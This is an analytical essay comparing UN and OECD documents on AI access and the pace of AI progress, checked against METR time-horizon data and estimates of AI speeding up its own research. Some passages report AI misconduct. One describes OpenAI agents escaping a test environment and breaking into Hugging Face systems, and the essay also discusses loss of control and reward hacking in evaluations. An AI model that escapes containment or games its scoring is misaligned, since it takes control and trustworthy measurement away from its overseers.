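The list doesn't mention how fast AI capabilities will advance. The Panel calls its items examples, so the omission doesn't mean that its members consider the question settled. When a Reuters reporter asked Bengio about economic risks, he said that nobody knew what AI would be capable of in five years, two years "or even 6 months", according to the UN transcript. A sentence saying this would have been one of the most useful in the list.

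He also argued that economists typically disagree about AI because they expect its capabilities to develop differently. A survey described in his own Panel's report suggests otherwise. Economists, AI researchers, policy professionals and forecasters estimated AI's effect on US productivity growth under different scenarios, and the great majority of the disagreement was among people assuming the same progress in AI, who differed over how the economy would absorb it. Much of the economic uncertainty would therefore remain even if forecasters agreed on capabilities, although the median estimate for 2030 rose from 1.2% a year to between 1.9% and 2.0% in the scenario of rapid progress.

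The planned thematic briefs have a similar omission. None of the possible subjects that the United Nations Panel named in July covers the pace of progress or the automation of AI research. The Panel named the environment, child safety, the effectiveness of governance instruments, AI in space, quantum technology, the law and financial markets. The list was open-ended, and the Panel promises in the executive summary that later work will "chart the trajectories" of AI. Governments can also ask for a brief on the pace of progress or the automation of research, because the Panel has said it is ready to take on new tasks from member states.

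### The launch

At the launch, Ressa and Bengio dropped the caution of the report's most careful sentence. Ressa said, "The pace is not slowing. It is accelerating," and gave the rise from 8% to 45% on Humanity's Last Exam as her example. Those two scores aren't enough to show acceleration. Bengio also spoke of "very rapid and accelerating progress", though later in the press conference he emphasised uncertainty more than anyone else. He said some researchers think AI has already reached a plateau. He saw no evidence for that, but said companies' progress could still stall the following month.

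News coverage mostly followed the stronger version. In *AI explained*, an article on the UN's own news site, Dickinson (2026) wrote that AI's capabilities "are accelerating". IPS's *UN Artificial Intelligence Panel Launches Report Ahead of Global Conference* (2026) opened with the claim that AI's acceleration is outpacing governments' capacity to regulate it. Many more people will read such articles than will read the page that includes the word "potentially".

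Ressa described the findings as "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", because 40 scientists from different backgrounds had to agree on them and the most contested claims needed the most evidence. Negotiation probably removed some alarming claims. But she also called the report the minimum that all the members agreed on, which conflicts with its disclaimer that no member has to endorse every point. The panel also doesn't seem to have negotiated the line about self-improving systems especially rigorously, since it has no citation.

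In remarks published by the United Nations, Secretary-General António Guterres told governments, "Do not wait." He argued that governments and the public lose influence over the result as AI advances without common rules. On the evidence dilemma, he therefore favoured acting early, a political position that the Panel, unlike him, is not free to take. He also said that AI, used well, could be the most powerful engine for development, and promised proposals to help countries build the capacity to deal with it.

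### Critics and replies

Reporters mainly criticized the Panel for describing an urgent problem and recommending nothing. Al Jazeera's correspondent asked why it had not proposed an international body to examine new models before their release. A reporter from AFP compared the Panel with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose scientists explained climate change 30 years ago but, in her view, did not get governments to solve it. The South African Broadcasting Corporation's reporter asked whether the UN was going about the process backwards, with policy arriving too late to control the technology.

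Bengio replied that mixing questions of fact with questions of what people want distorts the facts, and gave the political wrangling over the IPCC's summaries as an example. Ressa said that governments in Washington, Beijing and Manila could all use the report because it didn't tell them what to do. These are good reasons for a scientific panel to leave policy to others, especially when the United States had already accused the UN of exceeding its competence by creating the panel.

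The members did not keep their findings completely separate from recommendations. They came close to recommending policy when they wrote that "legal incentives are needed" to make companies develop safer systems, and that the most urgent shift in governance is from moderating content to regulating the design of systems that persuade people.

The ban on recommendations also can't explain the lack of a forecast. If the panel had reported that 25 of its 40 members expected time horizons to keep doubling at least every seven months until 2028, it would not have been recommending anything. Governments could have drawn their own conclusions, and readers could have checked the members' judgement later. The shortage of time is a better explanation, since a careful survey of 40 people is hard to fit into six weeks of writing.

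### The Geneva dialogue

The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July so that governments could discuss how to respond to the Panel's evidence. The United Nations (2026) announced in its press release that the findings would go before governments there and that over 30 of the Panel's 40 members would attend. Delegations had only five days between the release and the opening to read the 58-page report, check it with their own experts and prepare a response.

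Bengio said at the launch that governments had asked many questions about the AI divide, the concentration of power and their own sovereignty at the co-chairs' meeting with the General Assembly on 19 June. The Panel has promised to take the Dialogue's outcomes into account in its later work.

### The brief of September 2026

The Panel issued its first thematic brief on 21 September, on a subject that was not among those it had named in July. Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* gives the brief's main title as "AI Agents, Misalignment, and Loss of Human Control Risks". The brief draws its evidence from a July incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a restricted test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI software. It appeared less than three months after the incident, so the Panel can respond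 to events much faster than its annual reports would allow.

If the argument in the Panel's brief is right, rapid progress won't by itself remove misalignment and could make it more dangerous. Failures that come from a lack of knowledge or skill tend to become rarer as AI systems improve. But a misaligned system competently pursues a goal that conflicts with what people want, so better planning can make its unwanted behaviour more effective.

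Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained* also quotes the Panel as writing that the concern "is not only a question of speed". Safeguards designed today might fail once agents can understand and plan around them. A slowdown would give researchers more time to find better safeguards, but agents could still reach that level of ability. The Panel defines loss of control as a situation in which people can't reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. It warns that the eventual end of the July attack does not guarantee that people have such control today.

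On the same day, several members criticised how some people in the industry talk about AI risk. The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks* reports that AFP had asked them about a former Anthropic employee's statement that developers believed AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Joelle Barral, a Panel member and Google DeepMind executive, replied that "investing in fear is not that helpful" and that scientists should establish what they know and don't know. Ressa objected to treating the danger as either existential or unimportant.

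Bengio distinguished between what scientists know about the risks and what they can only "plausibly extrapolate" from the evidence, which experts still disagree about. The July report would have been clearer if the Panel had applied the same distinction to the speed of AI progress. The report gives measured benchmark scores and extrapolates to self-improving agents, but its list of future stages doesn't mark the difference. The Panel's first comprehensive report is due in 2027.

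## How the documents weigh development against faster progress

Four of the eight headline findings in the Panel's July report are about who owns AI, who can use it and who has a say in its development, although its September brief dealt with AI agents that people may be unable to control. Two other findings in the July report are about AI advancing faster than governments or about the agents that recent progress has produced. The other two UN documents devote even less space to the speed of progress. The three OECD documents follow no common pattern, and the OECD's 2026 scenarios are entirely about speed.

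### The six documents side by side

The tables below sort each document's main items by theme. "Access" covers items mainly about access to AI, the capacity to use or govern it, or the sharing of its gains and power. "Speed" covers items mainly about how fast AI improves or whether governments can keep up.

| UN documents | Advisory Body, 2024 | Resolution 79/325, 2025 | Panel, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
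| Purpose | Propose how the world should govern AI | Create the Panel and the Global Dialogue | Assess evidence on opportunities, risks and impacts |
| Audience | Governments, companies, civil society | Governments and the UN Secretariat | Governments |
| Items counted | 7 recommendations | 7 subjects for the Dialogue | 8 headline findings |
| Access | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Speed | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| AI research feedback loop | Absent | Absent | Described as already under way |
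| Dates or probabilities | A poll covering 18 months | None | A doubling time, but no dates for future stages |

| OECD documents | Expert group paper, 2024 | Capability indicators, 2025 | Scenarios, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Set priorities among future benefits, risks and policies | Compare AI with human abilities | Describe what AI could be like in 2030 |
| Audience | Governments | Governments, especially ministries of education and labour | Governments |
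| Items counted | 30 priorities | 9 scales | 4 scenarios |
| Access | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Speed | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| AI research feedback loop | Not among the priorities | Absent | One possible cause of acceleration |
| Dates or probabilities | None for the priorities | Ratings for late 2024 only | 2030, without probabilities |

Some items could reasonably be classified differently. The scientific panel that the Advisory Body recommended would have reported on technology trends, among much else, and open-source AI, one of the Dialogue's subjects, is partly a matter of access. Reclassifying either would not change the pattern, and page counts show a similar one. The United Nations Advisory Body's *Governing AI for Humanity* devotes 12 pages to sharing the benefits of AI, including the capacity network, fund and data framework, and four pages each to the scientific panel and a possible international agency.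 In the United Nations Panel's report, the four findings on access take up about six pages and the two on speed and agents about three.

However, the amount of space given to a topic is a poor measure of how much it alarmed the Panel. When the Panel's members wrote of "catastrophic outcomes", they meant the gap between AI's capabilities and methods for managing its risks, not the gap between rich and poor countries. Journalists could therefore find support for emphasizing either gap. The Next Web's *UN’s first global AI science panel* (2026) identified concentration as the Panel's central worry, while Dickinson, writing for the UN's own news service, began with AI moving faster than governments.

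### The UN's development reports

Two other UN reports, both from spring 2025, show the development framing more clearly. UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, warns in its *Technology and innovation report 2025* (2025) that AI and other new technologies are spreading faster than many governments can respond. This warning is about how fast the technologies spread, not how fast AI improves. UNCTAD projects an AI market of $4.8 trillion, roughly the size of Germany's economy, and CADE's *UNCTAD report urges inclusive AI development to avoid global divide* gives 2033 as the date. UNCTAD also estimates that AI could affect up to 40% of the world's jobs.

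Neither figure implies a particular level of AI capability, because companies could sell far more of today's AI, and a job counts as affected whether AI helps the worker or replaces them. But UNCTAD's advice that developing countries invest in infrastructure, data and skills does assume that these will still be useful when they are finished, which will take years.

The UN Development Programme's *Human Development Report 2025*, titled "A matter of choice", argues that AI's effect on people's lives depends on what societies decide to do with it, and it offers choices rather than a forecast. One of its main proposals is a "complementarity economy", in which people and AI work together instead of competing. This assumes that people will continue to have something to add. They do in the OECD scenarios where progress stalls, slows or continues at its present rate, since people still direct the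 work in all three. The assumption is much less secure in the fastest scenario, where AI matches or surpasses people in most or all cognitive abilities.

The UN bodies also reuse each other's figures. The Panel cites UNCTAD in reporting that 118 countries take no part in major discussions of AI governance. The Advisory Body had already counted 118 in 2024, based on seven initiatives outside the UN, so all three reports are almost certainly using the same count. The figure no longer describes who can take part, because every UN member could attend the Global Dialogue in July 2026.

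### The case for putting access first

Many governments and officials regard unequal access as the most pressing problem. The Group of 77 and China put capacity-building first in the 2025 negotiations. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, said in the UN press release for the Panel's report that AI's benefits go to places that already have institutions, skills and data.

None of the six documents adopts the view that talk of runaway progress is a distraction, but some members of the OECD's expert group came close to it. They thought artificial general intelligence already received too much attention, and one wanted governments to put AI's broad effects on society ahead of narrower safety questions.

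The best argument for focusing on development is that AI is already causing harm, so governments don't need a forecast to act. The United Nations Panel describes machine translation into Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, that turned "smallpox" into "syphilis" and "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". In 11 countries of the Global South, people have made sexualised deepfakes of an estimated 1.2 million children. In 2024 the Advisory Body asked experts who was particularly at risk over the next 18 months. Of the 188 who gave a meaningful answer, 46 named the Global South and 43 named marginalised communities.

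Better models also do little good where nobody can use them well. AI has helped screen more than 600,000 people in India for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. It saved patients' sight because an existing care network made sure they received treatment. In a trial with nearly a thousand secondary school students in Türkiye, an ordinary chatbot raised practice scores in mathematics by 48%, while a tutoring system that gave hints and guided students through each step raised them by 127%. In a later assessment, students who had relied on the ordinary chatbot did worse, a problem the tutoring system reduced. The tool's design mattered a great deal, and a ministry that only waited for more capable AI would overlook that.

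Funding is also scarce in developing countries. The Advisory Body cites an analysis of 9,000 companies working on the Sustainable Development Goals. Developing countries other than China had 7% of those companies and received 3% of the funding.

The Panel warns that research on AI's effects comes mostly from rich, English-speaking countries, so nobody knows the full scale of harm or benefit elsewhere. Some present harms also result from recent progress. People could not make convincing deepfakes cheaply until image models improved, and further improvements may enable abuses that development ministries have not planned for.

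The claim that talk of runaway progress distracts the UN from development is weaker, and the UN documents give it little support. While governments were negotiating resolution 79/325, the wording on development grew and the wording on speed was removed. A year later, the Panel still had twice as many headline findings on access as on speed and agents. The complaint may be fairer about press coverage or companies' public statements.

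### Progress that overtakes the plans

Yoshua Bengio comes closest to the opposite view, that rapid progress could make development plans obsolete before governments carry them out. In the Panel's press release, he said AI capabilities were outpacing science and governments' ability to adapt, and that science could not rule out catastrophic harm. He does not dismiss inequality, and co-chaired the Panel that gave it so much space. Members of the OECD's expert group who objected to 2035 as a target year for scenarios also thought AI might change too much before then.

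Development plans usually assume that a poor country will get richer by selling goods or services that need a lot of inexpensive labour, then using the income to move into better-paid work. The United Nations Advisory Body reproduced a list of AI's risks for emerging markets, credited to the International Finance Corporation, that includes the "obsolescence of traditional export-led path to economic growth". If AI can do the work of a call centre or a junior programmer for less than a low-wage country charges, that country loses a way to grow even if it has excellent access to AI.

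AI could also affect public finances. The United Nations Panel cites a model of full automation in which output rises roughly tenfold while real wages fall sharply. In the model, labour's share of income drops from around 60% towards zero once AI can do about 80% of tasks. Governments that rely on wage taxes would lose much of their revenue just as workers needed support, and they would find it difficult to tax profits instead if those went to companies abroad. The model is speculative, but hardly any national plans allow for such an outcome.

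A five-year plan adopted in July 2026 shows how much could change. If time horizons kept doubling every seven months, the tasks that AI could complete at the end of the plan would be

2^(60/7) ≈ 380

times as long as at the start. If they doubled every four months, the factor would be 2^15, or about 33,000. Neither number is a good forecast, because METR's tasks are mostly about software and a trend can break well within five years. But a government that plans as if AI will stay the same is also making a forecast, and a less plausible one.

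The main objection is that economies absorb new technology slowly, so the most advanced AI could improve enormously with little effect on a farming district. Factories had electricity for decades before it clearly raised their productivity, because owners had to redesign them around electric motors. A quarter of the world's population is still offline, and the Panel cites International Monetary Fund research that found fewer jobs exposed to AI in emerging and developing economies than in rich ones.

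This objection is stronger for benefits than for harms. A clinic needs training, equipment and reliable power before AI can help it diagnose patients, but an attacker on another continent can use AI to break into its records even if the clinic has never adopted it. Foreign customers can also cancel a contract with a call centre without waiting for local businesses to reorganise.

Even if AI progresses very fast, much of a normal development plan remains worthwhile. Electricity, schools and internet access are useful in every OECD scenario. The investments whose value depends on the pace of progress are narrower ones, such as training thousands of people for office jobs that AI may soon do.

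### Exposed to systems they cannot inspect

The Panel's own position is closer to a third view, in which concerns about access and speed support each other. The Panel says most UN members depend on AI that they cannot build, inspect, audit or fully adapt to local conditions. In a joint message quoted in Media Rights Agenda's *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Benefits Will Depend on Governance*, Bengio and Maria Ressa went further, warning that "the sovereignty of most nations is at stake". They argued that companies may not always sell AI as a commodity, as they do now, and that countries could eventually use it to dominate others.

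Developers build and test their safeguards mainly for a few languages, and the United Nations Panel reports that models produce unsafe outputs more readily in languages with little training data than in English. Safeguards may also miss local forms of abuse, such as the Panel's example of a scam in East Africa that uses mobile money platforms and messages in local languages. Testers in California might not think to look for it. An unnoticed weakness can do more damage in a more capable model, and there is less time to find it when new models appear faster. A national team that can test AI would therefore help a country both use the technology and protect itself.

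In cybersecurity, for example, frontier models, most recently Anthropic's Mythos, found many previously unknown flaws in widely used software in spring 2026. One had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Developers withheld such models from the public and gave them to selected organisations so that defenders could repair the flaws before attackers found them. Countries without a participating organisation had to rely on others to fix the software they used, and could not check their own government systems in the same way. They will still face attackers who obtain similar models later.

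The weakest part of the Panel's case is its evidence that poorer countries are especially exposed. The Panel says the Global South is "disproportionately vulnerable" to misuse because of limited resilience, and cites a paper about a multilingual dataset of stereotypes. That paper may help to show that AI handles many cultures badly, but it is poor evidence on whether a country can withstand a cyberattack. The Panel repeats the claim later with other references, and its evidence on unsafe outputs in different languages is more relevant. Many rich countries can't assess frontier AI either, so the claim depends on what happens after something goes wrong, when a country with few security specialists and little spare money will usually recover more slowly.

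Access and safety also sometimes conflict, most clearly over open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They let a country keep sensitive data at home, and the developer cannot cut off access. But users can remove the safeguards, and the developer cannot monitor misuse. As these models approach dangerous capabilities, people who want them released to reduce dependence and people who want them withheld because AI is advancing quickly both have more reason for their view. The Panel describes this as a gap that governments need to address, but does not say what level of capability would be too dangerous to release.

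The second conflict is over budgets. Hiring ten specialists who can test AI serves both aims, while buying computing power for a national language model mainly improves access. The Panel adds that wider access would open new markets for suppliers. Suppliers would presumably spend some of the extra revenue on developing more powerful models, so a successful access policy could slightly speed up progress.

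One way to handle the conflict is to put oversight first. In its 2024 response to the Advisory Body, Global Partners Digital argued that the UN should establish the capacity to monitor risks and harmonise standards before helping countries gain access. This would reduce the chance of spreading unsafe systems, but people who could benefit from a simple diagnostic tool would have to wait for institutions that may take years to set up. The delay is easier to justify for general-purpose agents than for narrow medical software, which the Panel says fits within existing health regulation.

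The view that the two concerns support each other has the best evidence of the three in its recommendations for independent testing, technical staff for regulators and shared incident reports. These measures would help even if AI progress stalled, and would help more if it accelerated. The evidence does not show that every measure to widen access also makes countries safer.

### What explains the balance

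The Advisory Body left out the AI research feedback loop and the Panel included it, though both worked under almost the same rule and no member of either had to endorse every point. It therefore seems less likely that the UN documents contain so little about speed because drafters dropped whatever was controversial to reach consensus.

The need for consensus explains more about resolution 79/325, which 193 governments adopted without a vote, but controversy alone was not enough to remove a subject from it. The references to the Sustainable Development Goals stayed even though the United States dissociated itself from them, because a large bloc of countries insisted on development. No bloc is known to have fought as hard for the wording on the speed of AI progress.

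The choice of members does not explain well why the Advisory Body's final report contains no estimate of rapid progress. The members included Mira Murati, then of OpenAI, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds research on catastrophic risks from AI. Few groups of that size would have had better access to people who worried about rapid progress.

Membership may have had more influence on the Panel. Eight of its 40 members are from African countries, twice as many as from the United States and China together, although those two countries have 90% of the computing power in the clusters that the Panel cites. A group with this membership is likely to take an interest in languages, dependence and local conditions. The Panel also produced the UN's most direct discussion of self-improving AI, so its broad membership evidently did not prevent it from addressing the subject.

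The evidence available at the time accounts for part of the change. New measurements make more detailed claims possible, though someone still has to ask for those claims. When the Advisory Body finished in September 2024, METR had not published its paper on time horizons and Epoch AI had not published its capabilities index. Hobbs and colleagues could draw on METR's work, and the Panel could draw on both. Still, the Advisory Body could have used older benchmarks or trends in computing power to discuss the pace of progress if it had wanted to. Governments adopted resolution 79/325 five months after METR's paper came out, with no wording on speed.

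The task each body received is the best-supported explanation for how much attention it gave to speed. The OECD's expert group is the best test because it was involved in both the 2024 priorities and the 2026 scenarios. For the priorities, the OECD asked members about importance and actionability, and only three of the 30 priorities concerned speed. For the scenarios, it asked how capable AI might be by 2030, and speed became the whole subject. Members were already interested in speed before the scenarios, since they had complained in September 2023 that the survey behind the priorities neglected it.

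Written terms of reference matter less than they might seem to. The Advisory Body's terms asked for recommendations on governing AI and did not mention the Sustainable Development Goals. Its members added the goals themselves, pointing out that the UN had been committed to economic and social progress since its founding. Governments left "capabilities" out of the Panel's mandate, but its members covered them anyway. The ban on prescribing policy has had a clearer effect. It explains why the Panel recommends so little about either access or speed, though it doesn't explain why the Panel gives access more space than speed.

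Six documents are too few to separate these causes completely. The ones that discuss speed in most detail are also the most recent, so their suitable task and the better data available to them could each explain the detail. The capability indicators are a useful exception because the OECD published them after METR's paper but designed them to measure the level of AI's abilities, not the pace of progress.

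## How the figures and expectations compare with later measurements

By November 2026, AI could complete longer software tasks than any of the OECD's four curves implied for that date. The reported doubling time for task length had fallen slightly below the Panel's range of four to seven months. AI does much worse on real research work inside the laboratories. Since the Panel's July report, METR and OpenAI have published estimates of how much AI speeds up its own development, though Anthropic removed most of the evidence behind METR's.

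### Time horizons in November 2026

METR updated its estimates on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays the main results as reported by The Information, a technology news site. Recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of tasks that models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. That is about tenfold growth a year, compared with eightfold at the fast end of the Panel's range. Faisal doesn't give the success rate for the week-long tasks, but it is probably METR's usual 50%.

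METR needed harder tasks because by early 2026 the best models could do most of the old ones. It estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) concluded that the apparent acceleration in those months might be a statistical artefact.

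The new tasks partly solve this problem. But according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the tasks' lengths are estimates, and any error in them directly affects the horizon.

Choices in the test set-up can also change a model's horizon. METR chooses the software that gives each model its tools, and it limits how much time and text the model can use. Its staff then check for reward hacking, in which an agent gets a passing score by exploiting the scoring system, and correct the results. The trend also depends on which models METR includes. When METR enlarged its task set in January 2026, it re-estimated the horizons of only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before (METR, 2026).

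### Against the OECD's four curves

The 80% curves of Hobbs and colleagues start from GPT-5's 26 minutes in August 2025, with a first doubling time of seven months. Their assumptions give these horizons:

| Scenario | February 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Stalls | 47 minutes | 52 minutes |
| Slows | 47 minutes | 1 hour 36 minutes |
| Continues | 47 minutes | 1 hour 55 minutes |
| Accelerates | 47 minutes | 2 hours 8 minutes |

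METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's 80% time horizon at 1 hour 10 minutes, about 1.5 times the February value on each of the four curves. The fastest curve would not have reached that level until late May. From GPT-5 to Opus 4.6, the 80% horizon doubled about every 4.2 months.

That estimate is also above 52 minutes, the upper limit in the scenario where progress stalls. Unless METR's figure is much too high, AI progress did not stall at its 2025 level, although it could still stall at a higher one.

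The November result, a working week of about 40 hours, is further above the curves, whichever success rate it refers to. The OECD's fastest scenario implies about 11 hours at a 50% success rate and two hours at 80%. The comparison is loose because METR has changed its tasks since it measured GPT-5.

These comparisons don't establish which scenario will describe 2030. After 15 months, the horizon under "Accelerates" is only a third longer than under "Slows", a difference smaller than METR's measurement errors. The curves don't separate clearly until later in the decade, so AI could be ahead of all four in 2026 and still slow enough to be on one of the lower curves by 2030.

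### Did progress speed up after 2024?

In May 2024, 74% of the Advisory Body's respondents expected technical change to accelerate over the next 18 months. They were probably right. On Epoch AI's index, the best models began to improve almost twice as fast around April 2024, and METR's doubling time for the length of tasks AI can complete shortened around October.

However, Epoch AI's turning point falls within the quarter that respondents used as their baseline, so the baseline already included part of the faster period. Neither measure is precise enough to isolate a single quarter.

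There is now evidence of a second acceleration, at Anthropic. METR used the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which includes unreleased models, and estimated that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

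With models from all developers included, the figure drops to 1.4. METR suggests that the index may have scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, which would exaggerate the later improvement, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. The first explanation would mean that Anthropic had accelerated by less than 1.9 times.

Whether progress appears to be accelerating depends heavily on unreleased models. The blogger thezvi acknowledges in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could reasonably see one jump in early 2026 and otherwise no change of pace.

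This second acceleration began about a month before the respondents' 18 months ended, so it is of little use in judging their forecast. It adds support to the Panel's statement that progress is "potentially accelerating", but it is not independent confirmation, because the same research group measured it using a version of the same index.

### What the Panel's benchmark scores can still measure

The scores in the United Nations Panel's report date from spring 2026. Two of the three benchmarks were already close to saturation. The formula behind Epoch AI's index gives a rough idea of how each score would change if AI improved by the same amount again:

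| Benchmark | Earlier score | Panel's latest score | After an equal further gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 8% | 45% | 89% |
| FrontierMath, tiers 1–3 | 19% | 88% | 99.6% |
| GPQA Diamond | 36% | 95% | 99.8% |

The same gain in ability would add 44 points on Humanity's Last Exam but only five on GPQA Diamond. Anyone who updated the Panel's chart with GPQA Diamond alone might conclude that progress had almost stopped. Mistakes in a benchmark's answer key further limit scores, because a model loses the point when its answer is right and the key is wrong.

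The Panel's 88% figure covers only the first three tiers of FrontierMath. Tier 4 is a separate set of harder problems, so a lower score on it would not mean AI had become worse at mathematics.

### AI that speeds up AI research

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, held about 15 interviews and examined internal data. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), they concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but they would not be surprised if the true multiple was 1.3 or 3.

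Bot Mutiny reports that METR's staff guessed AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If the pace of progress had doubled, for example, it would have risen by only about 20% without AI. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It saw no bottleneck likely to stop progress within 12 months, though its staff changed their minds about this several times as they learned more.

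Anthropic had been more cautious in public, saying in August that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the same report had a central estimate just below two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. The gap between "not yet doubled" and "about doubled" is much smaller than the uncertainty in either claim. Neither establishes a lasting doubling, because the faster period has lasted only about a year.

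Staff using Anthropic's best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, according to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express. That would fit a twofold gain in overall progress if AI made 55% of the work 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged.

Self-reports are poor evidence. In May, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey in an earlier risk report, citing the survey's small sample and the framing of its questions.

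#### Results from real research tasks

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that AI agents' success rate on actual research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October 2026. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run models. OpenAI says people remain central to the research.

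Applying METR's method to these success rates gives a rough time horizon for OpenAI's own research tasks:

| Success rate | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

At a 50% success rate, the horizon doubled about every five months, well within the Panel's range, but was still only about an eighteenth of a working week. At an 80% success rate, it barely grew. Each curve passes through only two points, and the 80% results lie far outside the data, so they are only rough estimates.

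The UN and OECD figures and expectations are consistent with Naam's finding, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict. Naam attributes the gap to the clear-cut tasks in benchmarks. He makes little use of Anthropic's data because the company has published less detail, so his argument doesn't refute METR's finding for Anthropic.

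METR's November tests support part of his case. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. An AI system that lacks the judgement these tasks require can speed up researchers without replacing them.

#### Can the loop sustain itself?

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) breaks the AI research feedback loop into three steps: better AI does more research work, more research work increases the total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. After METR's report, he considered the first step much stronger than he had before and expected AI to automate AI research sooner. He changed his mind less about the second step, because a shortage of computing power for experiments could still hold researchers back later. He concluded that an intelligence explosion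 was "far from inevitable".

A simple model shows why faster progress doesn't settle the question. Suppose that each improvement made by people leads AI to add a further improvement r times as large, which leads to another, and so on. If r is below 1, the total is

1 + r + r² + … = 1 / (1 − r)

If r is 0.5, each round of improvement is half the size of the last, so AI doubles the total effect of every human improvement, but the process fades out. It keeps growing by itself only if r is at least 1. AI could therefore double the pace of progress without the process sustaining itself.

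Some people who follow AI closely expect the stronger version. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the *AI 2027* scenario, now thinks the intelligence explosion will probably happen in 2027. The public evidence can't confirm or exclude this. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said revealing what drives the speed-up could give others "a roadmap" for going faster. That concern is reasonable, but withholding the information leaves governments relying on METR's judgement, and METR needs Anthropic's cooperation for access.

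### Which claims have held

The table compares each document's claims with measurements up to November 2026:

| Document | Held so far | Out of date | Cannot yet be judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory Body, 2024 | Experts' expectation of faster technical change | Discussion of AI in science without AI research | Undated "technical breakthroughs"; drastic change within five years |
| OECD expert group, 2024 | Concern that governments would fail to keep up | Importance ratings collected from 2023 | AGI "by 2027 or sooner", which some members wanted to study |
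| Capability indicators, 2025 | AI's relative weakness at judging its own knowledge | Ratings from before o3 and DeepSeek's R1 | AI's present level on the nine scales |
| Resolution 79/325, 2025 | No claim about speed | No claim about speed | Whether one report a year is enough |
| OECD scenarios, 2026 | Wide uncertainty about 2030 | A plateau at the 2025 level; the seven-month doubling time for recent models | Which scenario describes 2030 |
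| Panel, July 2026 | Progress has not slowed; agents would "soon" do tasks lasting days | The fast end of its doubling range; share of code as the main sign of a feedback loop | Self-improving agents and the other future stages |

The conclusion about the capability indicators is the least certain, because the results of METR's judgement tests fit the OECD's low rating for metacognition but cover only a small part of that scale. The Panel's success is also modest, since its July report came only four months before METR's update.

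### The cost of publication delay

A document's evidence ages while its authors draft and publish it. If time horizons double every T months, a delay of L months leaves a figure out of date by a factor of 2^(L/T):

| Evidence | Collected | Published | Delay | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory Body's poll | May 2024 | September 2024 | 4 months | 1.5 times | 2 times |
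| Capability indicators | November 2024 | June 2025 | 7 months | 2 times | 3.4 times |
| OECD scenarios | October 2025 | February 2026 | 4 months | 1.5 times | 2 times |
| Panel's report | May 2026 | July 2026 | About 1 month | 1.1 times | 1.2 times |

The actual gap was wider for the OECD's scenarios. Their curves began with GPT-5, an August 2025 model, but before the paper came out, METR had already estimated that Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon was about twice as long. Individual forecasters have also underestimated progress. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* describes a central forecast, made when Opus 4.5 still led, that the horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40. Opus 4.6 reached half the 24-hour figure within weeks, and by November the best models were at about 40 hours.

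The Panel published quickly, but governments will use its figures until it replaces them. If the next full report appears in July 2027, the May 2026 data will be 14 months old, and horizons could be four to 11 times as long. If the Panel instead published a short update every three months, each a month after its data cut-off, the data would never be more than four months old, and horizons could grow only 1.5 to 2 times as long in that period. This is feasible because testing a model typically takes METR one to two weeks or more. The Panel has also already promised progressive updates and issued a brief in September.

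Frequent updates could also mislead. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon was twice that of the previous leader, a model released two months earlier, but its confidence interval was very wide. A quarterly note that gave only the latest figure would have shown a doubling in two months. Each update would need to include the confidence interval, the longer trend and at least one measure of real work.

Even monthly reports would miss models that companies keep private. Anthropic finished training three of the unreleased models that METR examined between July and October 2026, and outsiders learned of the results only in November. OpenAI argues that laboratories should have to track and publicly report indicators of how much AI is speeding up its own development, which would give the Panel more recent evidence than public models can.
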